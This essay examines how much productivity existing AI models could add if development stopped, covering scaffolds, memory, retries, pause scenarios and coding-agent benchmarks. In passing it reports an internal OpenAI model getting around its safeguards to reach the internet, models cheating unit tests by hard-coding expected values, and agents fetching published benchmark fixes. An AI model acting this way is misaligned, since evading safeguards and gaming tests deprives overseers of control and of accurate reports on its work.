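# Unhobbling: how much productivity existing AI models could still add if they stopped improving

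## What unhobbling means and what a halt in model progress would hold fixed

Unhobbling means removing limits on how people use an artificial intelligence (AI) model, so that abilities it already has become useful in practice. Examples include giving a model a web browser, writing it clearer instructions, and rearranging an office so that somebody has time to check its output. The word dates from 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, used it for one of the sources of AI progress. It also bears on the narrower question of how much more people could get done with existing models if developers stopped improving them today.

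Capability overhang is the gap between what existing models can do and what people get from them. Its size matters to anyone weighing a pause in AI development, because with a large overhang the economy would keep changing substantially during the pause. It also matters to a firm deciding whether to reorganise around today's tools or wait for better ones. The natural unit for measuring it is labour productivity, meaning output per hour worked. Software development is the best main example because programmers adopted these tools early and a computer can check much of their work by running it.

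### One bug, with and without an agent

Suppose a web shop lets customers download their orders as a spreadsheet, and a customer in Leeds complains that an order from 3 April shows up as 4 March. To do this small job, someone has to find the code that writes the dates, correct it, and check that nothing else broke.

A language model takes in text and produces text, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that the developer sets during training. In pretraining, the first stage, the developer adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. In post-training, the developer adjusts them further so that the model follows instructions and works through problems. Fine-tuning means any adjustment of the weights after pretraining. Running the finished model is called inference, and every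 run uses computing power.

A programmer who has only the model pastes in the complaint and the function she suspects. The model returns a corrected function, which she copies into the file and tests herself. If the fault is in another file, the model never receives the text it needs.

A scaffold, which many programmers call a harness, is the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools, memory and a work loop. For the date bug, the scaffold sends the model the complaint and a list of commands for searching, opening and editing files and running the tests. When the model outputs a command, the scaffold executes it and feeds the result back in, repeating this until the tests pass or the budget runs out. The model and the scaffold together make a coding agent. The loop is similar on larger jobs. Osmani's *The Factory Model* describes agents that break a specification into subtasks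 and explore the code. When stuck, they search the history of past changes or ask a human colleague, and they keep going until the output meets the acceptance criteria.

How reliably an agent fixes the date bug depends a lot on the setup. Perhaps nobody has told it how to start the tests, or that the shop has British customers. Elicitation is the effort to get a model to perform as well as it can. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) uses "level of elicitation" to mean the improvement from optimising scaffolds, tools and prompts, and gives low-elicitation and high-elicitation forecasts for the same benchmarks. A model's score on such a benchmark always depends on the setup it was tested in.

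### What Aschenbrenner put under the word

Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, projected AI progress from three trends: more computing power for training, more efficient algorithms, and unhobbling, which he considered the hardest to quantify. He gave the example of a person who has to answer a hard math problem with the first thing that comes to mind. Most people would fail, but they would do far better with a scratchpad. Language models also answered immediately until users began asking them to reason step by step, a technique called chain of thought.

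One difference among the six items on his list mattered little for his purpose but matters a great deal for a frozen model, one whose weights no longer change.

| Item on the list | Aschenbrenner's illustration | Does it change the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (training on people's ratings of answers) | Raters liked a small model trained this way as much as an untreated one over 100 times larger | Yes |
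| Chain of thought | Worth more than ten times the effective training compute on maths and reasoning | Not as a prompt; yes when developers train the habit in |
| Scaffolding | GPT-4 solved about 2% of SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and 14–23% inside the Devin scaffold | No |
| Tools | ChatGPT could browse the web and run some code | Access does not; training a model to use tools well does |
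| Context length (how much text a model can take in at once) | From 2,000 tokens with GPT-3 to over a million with Gemini 1.5 Pro | Usually |
| Other post-training improvements | GPT-4 rose from about 50% to 72% on MATH, a set of competition problems | Yes |

Scaffolding is the only form of unhobbling wholly available to someone who cannot change a model's weights, so past gains from unhobbling are a poor guide to what a frozen model could gain. In Aschenbrenner's best example, METR, an organisation that evaluates models, tested GPT-4 on a set of agent tasks. The base model succeeded at 5%, the version post-trained for release at 20%, and later versions, with better post-training, tools and scaffolds, at nearly 40%. That is a nearly eightfold gain from one base model, but the first fourfold came entirely from training. If GPT-4 had been frozen on its release day, the remaining gain would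 have been a doubling at most, and probably less, because further post-training contributed to that as well.

The same goes for much of what followed. In 2024 Aschenbrenner complained that models lacked long-term memory, could not operate a computer and mostly answered without thinking first. Developers have since fixed the last of these problems through training. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, point out that letting earlier models compute for longer did not help very much, and that reinforcement learning (training by reward for good results) made later models benefit from the extra computation. Aschenbrenner had expected that long stretches of reasoning would need a new kind of training. Someone in 2024 who could try any number of prompts but not change the weights would have missed perhaps the biggest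 unhobbling of the following two years.

Aschenbrenner adds unhobbling to the other two trends, as though a given improvement in scaffolds helped every model about equally. Goemans and colleagues give reasons to doubt this. They argue that basic tools add less and less as models become broadly competent, while complicated arrangements, such as several agents working together with many tools, can help stronger models more. If they are right, a halt shortly after a major release would leave a larger overhang than a halt a year later, because nobody would yet have built the scaffolds that bring out the new model's abilities. An estimate of the remaining gains therefore has to specify the date of the halt as well as the model. Aschenbrenner also thought unhobblings were "likely finite".

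### The claim that today's models are enough

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania who writes about AI at work, argued in June 2026 that the models available then were enough to bring large change over five or more years, even if development stopped. According to Penn Today's *The gap between open and closed AI models might be shrinking*, he already thought, well before the models of 2026 existed, that open systems would likely take years to integrate fully with the world even with no further progress.

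In *AI Is an Assistant, Not a Replacement*, Wall Street Journal technology columnist Christopher Mims describes how users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found a way to get finished programs from it without human intervention. Mollick called the discovery a case of capability overhang. Mims describes the programs as "bug-free", which is a strong claim for any software, but the example is still a good one because users discovered the ability by experimenting with a product they already had.

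The software engineer Steve Yegge reached a similar conclusion for different reasons, also in June 2026. In *The Flat Curve Society*, he expects model progress to continue, but to hardly matter to most companies, because governments and developers will restrict the strongest models and leave those companies with roughly the present generation. He thinks today's models are "plenty good enough" to transform coding and other knowledge work, and that the change will take a big effort over several years. He also thinks they are still too easy to confuse or manipulate to replace a trained customer service representative. So he expects the transformation to come from people working differently with these models, and he still expects companies to need engineers.

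Statements like these conflate the size of the gain with the time it takes. Slow integration is not evidence of a large overhang, because a firm can spend six years fitting a tool into its procedures and end up 3% more productive. Mollick may well be right about how many years it will take, but that leaves open the more interesting question of how large the gain will be. "Large change" could mean anything from new job descriptions to a visible rise in national output. Testing the claim requires specifying what stays fixed, what the gain consists of, and how much of it people already have.

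### Three versions of the halt

"If models stopped improving" can mean at least three different things, and they give different answers.

In a strict halt, the weights, prices, and amount of computing people use on each task all stay fixed. The web shop's programmer can still write better instructions, switch to a better scaffold, learn to use it, and persuade her colleagues to review fixes faster. More people can also start using the agent. But each attempt at the date bug costs the same as today, and she gets no more attempts than she does now.

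A middle halt keeps the weights fixed but lets spending on inference, and its price, change. A programmer can then run the agent five times on the same bug and keep an attempt that passes the tests, or let it work for an hour instead of ten minutes. Goemans and colleagues call the result an inference gain, and within limits it can substitute for a better model. In one of their examples, a new method of combining many attempts brought Qwen3-4B, a small open model, level with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. In another, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using between 1.5 and 2.5 times as many tokens. On these benchmarks, a model only has to find the right answer. Extra attempts help much less when a programmer must read five candidate fixes for a bug that has no test.

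It would be a mistake to extrapolate the historical fall in AI prices to a world without new models, because much of that fall has come from new models that match old ones for less money. Aschenbrenner's example was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which outperformed the original GPT-4 at roughly a tenth of the cost. A freeze on weights would have kept it off the market. Under a middle halt, cheaper inference has to come from better chips, better software for running the same model, or thinner profit margins.

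A loose halt also allows fine-tuning that takes little computing. The shop might adjust an existing model's weights on its own code, so that the model follows the shop's conventions without a reminder. Goemans and colleagues count fine-tuning for a narrow use as a systems gain, along with scaffolds and tools, because it leaves the general base model unchanged. Aschenbrenner remarks that the improvements on his list often use only a fraction of the computing that pretraining takes, and his list includes the human-feedback training that turned raw text predictors into ChatGPT. If the loose halt allowed any training that used much less computing than pretraining, it would let in most of what people ordinarily call model progress. It is more useful to set the limit by purpose, so that a firm may adapt a model to its own narrow work but nobody may release a generally stronger one.

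These versions of a halt can be compared with recent delays at Anthropic and OpenAI. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for developers to improve models' capabilities more slowly, though he said progress would still seem fast (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Two months later he announced a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining Anthropic's next model (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The delay was meant to give Anthropic time to improve the security around the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits what its developers intend (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). OpenAI had also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised access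 to the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that the delay does not change the availability of Anthropic's current models. Customers can still buy as much inference as they can afford, so the strict halt does not describe this case. Chips that would have trained the next model can, in principle, serve users of the current one, which would lower prices. A pause on large training runs would also still allow small fine-tuning jobs unless the rule specifically covered them. The middle and loose versions are therefore the realistic ones. A delay in pretraining alone is looser still, because a developer could keep post-training its existing base models and release the results as new products.

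A pause might, however, slow some of the engineering that makes existing models cheaper to run. Rojas reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees to alignment work, including people who worked on inference.

Some people want a much wider pause. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and seek an international deal. Amodei rejects this as "both infeasible and undesirable". A pause on all AI research might stop the laboratory teams that build scaffolds, but it probably would not stop a programmer from rewriting her instruction file or a manager from changing who approves a release.

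Goemans and colleagues, who write about risk rather than productivity, use "non-model gains" for improvements that do not come from a better base model. These gains cost little compared with pretraining, people with modest resources have achieved them, and the recipe for a scaffold spreads freely once it is known, so rules aimed at training runs miss them. Goemans and colleagues establish that the gains would continue if base models stopped improving, but say little about how large they would be. They rely on examples, call for better metrics, and concede that most systems built on frontier models do not meaningfully advance the frontier of capability. That concession matters less for productivity, because a scaffold that brings an ordinary office up to what experts already manage might add a lot to output without advancing the frontier.

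### Four places where the gain goes missing

If the weights never change again, the shop in the date bug example can lose the benefit of its model in four ways.

The scaffold gap is the difference between a model's results in the scaffold people typically use and its results in the best one available. For example, a scaffold that cannot run the shop's tests will leave more bad fixes uncorrected than one that can.

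The user gap is the difference between what typical and skilled users get from the same model and product. For example, one programmer types "fix the dates", while another supplies the complaint, the date format she wants and a test that currently fails.

The workflow gap is the productivity gain lost because the work around the model (specifying, reviewing, testing, approving) has not kept up with it. For example, an agent might finish a fix in six minutes that then waits days for a reviewer.

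The adoption gap is the gain lost when people don't use AI at all on work it could help with. A third programmer at the shop, for example, fixes the bug by hand.

These gaps are easier to define than to separate in practice. Yegge recounts a training experiment at Netflix that grouped engineers by how many tokens they used on a heavy day: none for those without a coding agent, about 4 million for those working with one agent, and 12 to 15 million for those running three or four without watching them. Five hours of training, given to a whole team on its real work, moved people up a group, and 96% of the trainees were still working with an agent six weeks later. The move from zero to 4 million tokens closes part of the adoption gap, while the move from 4 million to 12 million falls mostly within the user gap. However, tokens only measure use, and Yegge, who is relaying a talk he heard, calls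 the effect on productivity large and positive but gives no figure.

A quarrel over Google shows how much depends on where the line falls. Willison quotes Yegge's rough division of the industry's programmers: 20% power users of agents, 20% who refuse AI outright, and 60% who still use chat-style tools. Yegge said that Google looked the same. Osmani replied for Google that more than 40,000 of its software engineers use agentic coding every week. Both could be right. Someone who starts an agent once a week has left the adoption gap and may be nowhere near the end of the user gap, and a count of weekly users cannot tell the two apart. (OpenAI's figures on how its customers use its products face the same question.)

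The remaining gain is the potential minus what people have already realised. The usual experiment doesn't measure this, because it compares people who have AI with people who do not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programmer closes 10 bugs a week without AI and 12 with the agent as she uses it now, and could close 15 with the same model if everything around it were at its best. The whole effect of AI could reach 50%, and she already has 20%. Her remaining gain is the increase from 12 to 15, or 25%. A colleague who still works without AI could gain the full 50%, but only if the agent suits his bugs as well as it suits hers. He may have less to gain than she had, because people who stand to gain most tend to start first.

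The four gaps are not independent, so measuring each one separately and multiplying the results could overstate or understate their combined effect.

Sometimes two improvements repair the same failures. Say an agent fixes 50 bugs out of 100. A better scaffold that finds and runs the tests raises this to 65. A skilled user who keeps the old scaffold but tells the agent how to run the tests also reaches 65. Together the two might fix only 67, because either one is enough to get the tests run. Multiplying the two gains would give 1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69 times the original, or about 84 bugs, which is too high. Similarly, the trick that Claude Code's users discovered counts towards the user gap while only a few people know it, and towards the scaffold gap once a developer builds it into a product that others have yet to adopt.

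In other cases, the improvements add more together than they do separately. Suppose the shop uses AI for half of its working hours and is 20% more productive in those hours, so its total output is 10% higher. Doubling the gain in those hours would raise the total gain to 20%, and so would extending the present gain to all hours. Each change alone adds ten percentage points, but both together add thirty, bringing the total to 40%. Multiplying the two separate improvements would predict a total of only about 31%.

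Bottlenecks limit the gains more severely. If reviewers can check 20 fixes a week and the agents already produce 20, a better scaffold may add nothing to what the shop ships until someone reorganises the reviewing. Reorganising also has a limit, which Yegge calls the "discernment horizon", the hardest answer a person can judge. Adding reviewers doesn't help with answers beyond it.

Measuring the whole gain at once is safer. This means comparing an ordinary team that uses its ordinary scaffold and procedures with a skilled team that uses the best scaffold and a reorganised process, on the same work with the same frozen model. The gain can then be divided among the gaps, but each gap's share depends on the order in which they are closed. In the bug example, the scaffold accounts for 15 of the 17 extra fixes if it is added first and 2 if it is added second.

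## Telling missing tools from missing abilities

An estimate of what a frozen model could still add has to leave out work that the model can't do with any scaffold. Failures caused by a missing ability are hard to recognise from the output alone. If the agent returns a wrong fix for the date bug, the cause could be a file it never opened, an unlucky run, or reasoning beyond the model's ability, and the wrong fix may look the same in each case.

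A programmer can usually tell these causes apart with some cheap experiments:

1. Run the agent on the same bug ten more times and change nothing. If it succeeds four times, the model has the ability and the problem is consistency.
2. If it never succeeds, read the log of a failed run and supply whatever was missing, such as the right file, the command that starts the tests, or the fact that the customers are British. If the agent now succeeds, it lacked a tool or a piece of information.
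3. If it still fails, cut out the step where it goes wrong and give the model that step alone, with the relevant text and nothing else. Success here means that the clutter or length of the job caused the failure.
4. Try any repair that worked on bugs that nobody looked at while designing it.

Fresh bugs matter because an engineer can do the hard part herself without noticing. If she adds "the export reads the month before the day" to the instructions, the agent will fix the bug, but she will have found the cause. Elaborate scaffolds for narrow jobs carry the same risk, because their designers may have written the hard decisions into the script.

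If a model still fails after all this, it probably lacks the ability, though that conclusion is provisional. Before chain-of-thought prompts were in use, the same experiments would have wrongly suggested that models couldn't solve many maths problems. At any given time, the list of apparently missing abilities is therefore too long, and nobody knows by how much.

### What the parts of a scaffold repair

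*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) lists seven functions of the scaffold: building the context (the text the model receives at each step), running tools, managing memory, managing skills, controlling execution, handling feedback, and recovering from errors. Each function addresses a different kind of failure and has a drawback.

Tools help when a model fails because it lacks access to something or can't work exactly enough. Without a connection to the shop's database, a model can't find out that the Leeds order dates from 3 April. A model that adds up a long column of prices token by token may also make a mistake that a one-line program would avoid. Connecting a tool is often quick, but its description and output then take up space in the context, and access brings the risk that a model able to correct the database will wreck it instead.

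A scaffold adds every command and result to the text for the next step, until the model's context window is full. It can reduce this crowding by trimming or summarising. Trimming shortens old results by a fixed rule, which needs no extra call to the model but may cut a line that matters later. Summarising the session takes an extra call and can lose the reasons behind a decision. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who hosts a podcast about AI, complains that Claude Code often reversed an optimisation they had worked out together, because the summary left out the explanation. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) cites a measurement by Zahn and Chana in which this kind of summarising lost 60% of the facts in the context.

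### Trimming in a very small window

In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) tested trimming the transcript while keeping the model fixed. The main experiment used the open model Qwen3.6 and 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the SWE-bench software problems. In the control, the scaffold sent the model the whole transcript at every step and stopped the run when the transcript no longer fitted, even if the fix was unfinished.

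The treatment changed the scaffold in three ways. Once the prompt filled half the window, the scaffold kept the four newest tool results whole and cut older ones to their beginning and end, keeping less of a result the older it was. In one run, it cut a result from 26,684 characters to 512. It also detected stalls, such as the same command failing repeatedly or the model rereading files without editing anything, and sent the model a message to try something else. It also corrected or blocked a few predictable bad commands.

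In a window of 20,480 tokens, complete solutions rose from 43 to 72. Lewis repeated the comparison on the same tasks with more room.

| Context window (tokens) | Solved with the full transcript | Solved with trimming and stall responses |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

The treatment did help in the small window. It solved 34 tasks that the control missed, and missed 5 that the control solved. With the same settings, another open model, Devstral, went from 22 solutions to 53. But Lewis shrank the window on purpose, to create pressure. Enlarging it raised the control's score by 59 (last row), about twice as much as the treatment did in the small window. This comparison is rougher than the ones within a row, because the runs at different window sizes took place at different times. Results were similar on 316 reading-heavy tasks from the harder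 SWE-bench Pro. In a window of 49,152 tokens, the control solved 31 and the treatment 72, while in the large window they solved 101 and 99.

The experiment shows that a scaffold can recover part of what a model loses when it runs short of space, but it gives little idea of the scaffold gap for someone whose context window is already large. The control is weaker than the products people use, because it stopped when its context filled, whereas Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex compact the context as it fills. The treatment used about twice as many prompt tokens as the control (81 million against 38 million), partly because it kept going, and a strict halt would not allow that extra computing. We also can't tell how much of the gain came from trimming and how much from the stall messages, because Lewis switched them on together.

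### Memory and written guides

By default, an agent that fixed a date bug yesterday has no memory of the fix today. A scaffold with external memory stores something from each job and puts it back into the context when a similar job comes up.

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, measured this with a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B. They arranged 109 tasks into four streams, each in a single environment, such as one code repository or one database. The agent kept transcripts of its earlier attempts and their results in its context. Each task was scored on attempts made before the agent had any experience of it, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks. With frozen weights, the best way of keeping transcripts raised average success from 28.8% to 49.4%. Also updating the weights through reinforcement learning raised it to 51.6%,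 so the frozen model achieved about nine tenths of the total improvement.

Agents with access to old transcripts looked things up less often, which saved effort, but worryingly, they also frequently skipped inspecting and verifying the current task. Reinforcement learning partly restored those habits. Someone with a frozen model would have to restore the checks another way, perhaps with a scaffold that prevents the agent from finishing until the tests have run.

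A skill guide is a page of instructions for one kind of job, which the scaffold adds to the model's context when relevant. It supplies a procedure the model hasn't been given. For example, a model that is able to issue refunds may still get them wrong because it hasn't been told that the shop refunds postage only on damaged goods. An expert has to spend time writing the guide and keeping it up to date.

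The agent can also write its own rules. Tablan and two colleagues tested this on simulated customer service for a bank, with 97 tasks and about 700 policy documents that the agent could already search. After each conversation, the agent wrote itself a rule of the form "when this happens, do that". When it was told only whether it had succeeded, its success rate rose to 1.6 times the baseline. When it was also shown the correct actions after a failure, the rate reached 2.6 times the baseline. All three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system they tested. Each task also appeared four times, so the test resembles handling recurring requests more than new ones.

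Their results include an example of the second experiment listed above, supplying what was missing. Without memory, the agent never solved 84 of the 97 tasks. With corrections, it solved 22 of those but still failed the other 62, even though the correct actions had gone into its notes. It may have searched for the wrong rule, or the rule may have left out too much. Either way, a written procedure was not enough for most of the hard tasks.

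Memory can also do harm. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) had agents answer 40 questions about an unfamiliar database whose tables changed halfway through. Agents often held on to early beliefs that were wrong or out of date. Across six such domains, the benchmark measured how much of the possible improvement each system captured, which is its gain from experience divided by the most it could have gained. An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or a quarter.

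With GPT-5.4, an elaborate system that maintains a "playbook" captured 8.6% at $62.80 a run, while keeping the history in context captured 20.1% at $18.40. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history beats dedicated memory systems. The expensive systems did perform poorly, but the conclusion is a little too sweeping, because one dedicated memory system, Mem0, matched plain history on both gain and cost.

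### Retries, tests and the arithmetic of reliability

Many failures come from inconsistency. If a job has 20 steps, each step works 98% of the time, and one bad step ruins the job, the agent will succeed with probability 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67. About a third of jobs fail even though the agent rarely gets a step wrong. To finish 90% of them, it would need about 99.5% reliability per step.

Checking each step helps a great deal. If a perfect test checks every step and allows one retry, a step fails only when both tries fail, which happens 4 times in 10,000 (0.02²), and the 20-step job succeeds 99% of the time. If the test catches only half the errors, the job succeeds about 81% of the time. Both figures assume that an undetected error ruins the whole job. Real work is more forgiving, because an agent often notices at step 12 that step 9 went wrong.

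The same reasoning applies to retrying a whole job. Suppose an agent fixes 60% of bugs in one try. If its failures are independent and a perfect test identifies any correct fix, all three of three tries fail with probability 0.4³ = 0.064, so the agent fixes about 94%. If it stops at its first success, it needs 1.56 tries on average, so the computing bill rises by about half. Writing a test good enough to choose between the attempts usually costs more.

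The 94% is an upper limit that real agents seldom reach, because some bugs are harder than others. If an agent fixes half the bugs 90% of the time and the other half only 30% of the time, one try still succeeds 60% of the time on average, but most retries go to the harder half. Imperfect tests lower the success rate further. In the table's example, the test accepts every good fix but also passes one bad fix in five.

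| What happens on each try | Fixed after up to three tries |
|---|---|
| Every bug yields 60% of the time, perfect test | 94% |
| Half the bugs yield 90% of the time and half 30%, perfect test | 83% |
| Every bug yields 60% of the time, test passes one bad fix in five | 85% |
| Half yield 90% and half 30%, test passes one bad fix in five | 77% |
| The agent always fixes 60 bugs in 100 and never the other 40 | 60% |

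If the shop uses the imperfect test and all the bugs are equally hard, even unlimited tries would correctly fix only 88% of them. The other 12% would get bad fixes that the shop believes are good.

Measurements suggest that a model's errors on repeated tries are strongly correlated. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, asking each question six times. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered 68.7% correctly on one try. If its tries were independent, at least one of four would have been right 99% of the time, but the actual figure was 83.6%. Extra tries barely helped the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 97.8% on one try and 97.9% on the best of four.

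Passing a test doesn't prove that a bug is fixed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, told Patel in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* that models perform well with a good feedback loop and struggle without one. He said they also find ways to cheat unit tests, for instance by hard-coding the expected values. If the date bug's test checks only the Leeds order, code that just prints 3 April for that order will pass. Retrying increases this risk, because each attempt is another chance to pass the test without fixing the bug.

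Sub-agents are further copies of a model that the main agent starts, each with an empty context and a piece of the job. They keep the main agent's context from getting crowded, since a sub-agent can search 200 files and send back only the three that matter. But they use extra tokens, and details get lost when one agent hands work to another, much as they do in a summary. Programmers also use sub-agents as reviewers, but a reviewer that runs on the same model probably misses the same things, and a different model may do so as well. In Kelly and colleagues' set, 15 of the 18 models got one spatial question wrong, while the models had very little trouble with its three sister questions, which used the same logic.

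### Errors that more thinking does not repair

A middle halt would let people buy more reasoning from the same model, so it matters which failures extra reasoning can fix. The clearest evidence on images comes from Kelly and colleagues, who found that reasoning helped Gemini 4 Carbon a great deal on text questions but very little on images. They grouped their questions into families of four near-identical ones, and counted a family as solved only if the model answered all four correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in all. When they cut the model's reasoning effort from high to low, its score on maths and rule-following families fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while its score on vision families fell from 69.9% to 66.8%.

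Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. The models miscounted objects, or misjudged where something was or which way an arrow pointed. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate collection of 2,876 short questions about images, also reports that models are consistently weak at visual tasks that are easy for people.

In this case, a new model helped where more effort had not. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 30.5% of the vision families at its highest setting, and its successor, Fable 5.2, solved 62.4%. If releases had stopped at Fable 5.1, its users would have had no obvious way to get that improvement.

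The benchmark makes the problem look worse than it is in ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues allowed no tools and kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed. A program that crops and enlarges part of an image might prevent some of the miscounting. Sometimes a tool can make the image unnecessary. For example, an agent that cannot tell from a screenshot whether the shop's download button overlaps the logo can read both positions from the page's code. That will not work for a customer's photograph of a damaged parcel, which has no underlying code. Whether a missing ability reduces productivity therefore depends on the job as well as the model.

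### Whether a frozen model can learn a job

Patel thinks that repairs of this kind miss the main problem. When he wrote in June 2025, he had spent more than a hundred hours building small tools for his podcast that used language models to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. He rated the results five out of ten and kept hiring people. His human editors had improved over months by noticing small things about his taste and his audience. The models improved within a session, after he had rewritten a few paragraphs for them, but lost those gains when it ended.

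Patel compares the user's position to teaching the saxophone by post. A student makes one attempt and leaves at the first mistake, and the teacher writes notes for the next student, who has to play from the notes alone, which no notes could make possible. If AI progress stopped, Patel would expect less than 25% of white-collar employment to go away. That forecast is about jobs, and productivity could still rise a lot even in offices that kept all their staff.

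He was answering Douglas and Trenton Bricken, another Anthropic researcher, who had both said on his podcast a month earlier that white-collar work would be automated within about five years even if progress stalled. In that conversation, however, they assumed only that algorithms would stop improving, while models could still be trained for one job after another. Douglas says that "the current suite of algorithms are sufficient" if developers collect enough of the right data, and Bricken says it would pay even if somebody had to "hand spoon every single task to the model". A strict or middle halt would rule out this training, and a loose halt would permit only what each firm does for its own narrow work. Their claim may be right, but it is not evidence about what a frozen model could do.

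Others dispute Patel's diagnosis. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied under Patel's essay that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably handle the podcast tasks. He also thought that something other than a lack of on-the-job learning held AI back on most useful tasks, and that the coding agents of the time mostly failed because they were poor agents or got confused. The newsletter Interconnects called continual learning, as Patel presents it, "a systems problem rather than a learning problem", which better context management would address.

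Dario Amodei made a similar argument to Patel in February 2026. He said unfamiliarity with the codebase was not among the main complaints he heard about Claude Code. A model can read a million tokens, which would take a person days or weeks, and he described learning from context as a somewhat weaker and shorter version of learning on the job. Patel replied that coding is special because the codebase is already an external memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei thought this supported his own view, because it means a model can get what it needs by reading.

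They are both right about coding, but they disagree about how many other jobs leave such a complete written record. For the other jobs, Amodei's remedy is very long contexts, which is only partly available to a frozen model. When Patel objected that models get worse as the context grows very long, Amodei replied that developers could train them at longer lengths, which changes the weights. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* also presents very long contexts as a route to continual learning. It estimates that context length has recently grown by a factor of 30 a year, but much of that growth comes from new model releases and would end if they stopped. If a job produced 30,000 tokens a day, a million-token window would be full in about a month, and from then on the scaffold would have to choose what to drop.

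Forecasts of when continual learning will be properly solved have varied a lot. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, while Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, sided with Patel. In December 2025, on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, Patel expected early versions within a year and human-level learning five to ten years after that.

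The experiments of 2026 partly support both camps. The best system that Asawa and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its plain history in context, captured 25.4% of the possible improvement. Stronger models have come out since, so the figure would probably be higher by the end of 2026, but 25.4% is far below what an employee who has settled in would achieve. But the frozen model in Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiment improved by 20 percentage points from its own past attempts, which Patel's saxophone students could not have done.

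That experiment had clear right answers and a grader that reported them, and each stream had at most 44 tasks. Patel's editors work with vaguer feedback over many months. Evidence on that kind of learning is scarce, partly because many benchmarks test whether an agent can recall its past rather than whether it acts better because of it, as *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out. Until someone measures it, an estimate for a frozen model can reasonably include gains from memory where the work leaves a written record and mistakes show up quickly, as in most programming. The estimate should include much smaller gains for work like editing a podcast.

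## Measuring what a better scaffold adds to a fixed coding model

Experiments on one part of a scaffold, such as trimming or memory, don't measure how much a programmer would gain by replacing the whole thing. To measure that, researchers run the same model in two scaffolds and compare the scores. Their published results range from no difference to a difference of nearly 48 percentage points. Much of the disagreement comes from how they ran the tests and how bad the worse scaffold was.

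### The rerun as a control

A sound comparison has five steps:

1. Fix the model, including its exact version and how much reasoning it does.
2. Fix the tasks and the budget, which includes the time limit, the number of steps and any access to the internet.
3. Run the model on every task in each scaffold.
4. Run each combination again on the same tasks without changing anything. This is a rerun.
5. Compare the scaffolds task by task, and check whether swapping them changed more than the rerun did.

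Most published comparisons don't include a rerun, which matters because agents' results vary between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, using three models and two scaffolds. The score of an unchanged setup varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. If a developer rewrites a prompt and the score rises by 2 points, the gain may therefore be random variation.

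More runs reduce random error, but only with the square root of their number. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that it takes about 9 runs to detect a gain of 2 points and about 36 to detect a gain of 1 point.

Testing many scaffolds and reporting the spread makes the problem worse. If seven scaffolds are equally good and chance gives each score a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest score will still exceed the lowest by about 4 points on average.

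### Seven models in three production scaffolds

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) is the most careful test so far. They ran Claude Opus 5.5 and six models from Chinese developers in three scaffolds that programmers use for real work, changing the scaffolds as little as possible. Claude Code and OpenCode are full products with long instructions, several tools and automatic summarising. mini-SWE-agent is deliberately tiny, with a command line as its only tool. Liu and Han repeated the runs for every model, and for five of the seven they did so in all three scaffolds.

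The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified. One set, hard45, contains all 45 tasks that annotators expected to take an engineer more than an hour. The other, pool447, contains the remaining 447 tasks that worked in the experimental setup, of which 445 could be scored.

They also cut off internet access because, in early runs with it, the DeepSeek and Qwen models looked up the published fix in 71% of attempts. The models passed 96% of those attempts, compared with 71% of the attempts in which they never used the network. A scaffold with better web tools would therefore have seemed to improve the models' programming when it was only helping them find published fixes.

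The table gives the share of hard45 tasks that each model passed, averaged over its runs.

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23% | 31% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 44% | 39% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 49% | 49% | 42% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 46% | 42% | 40% |
| HY4-Preview | 52% | 56% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52% | 46% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81% | 82% | 84% |

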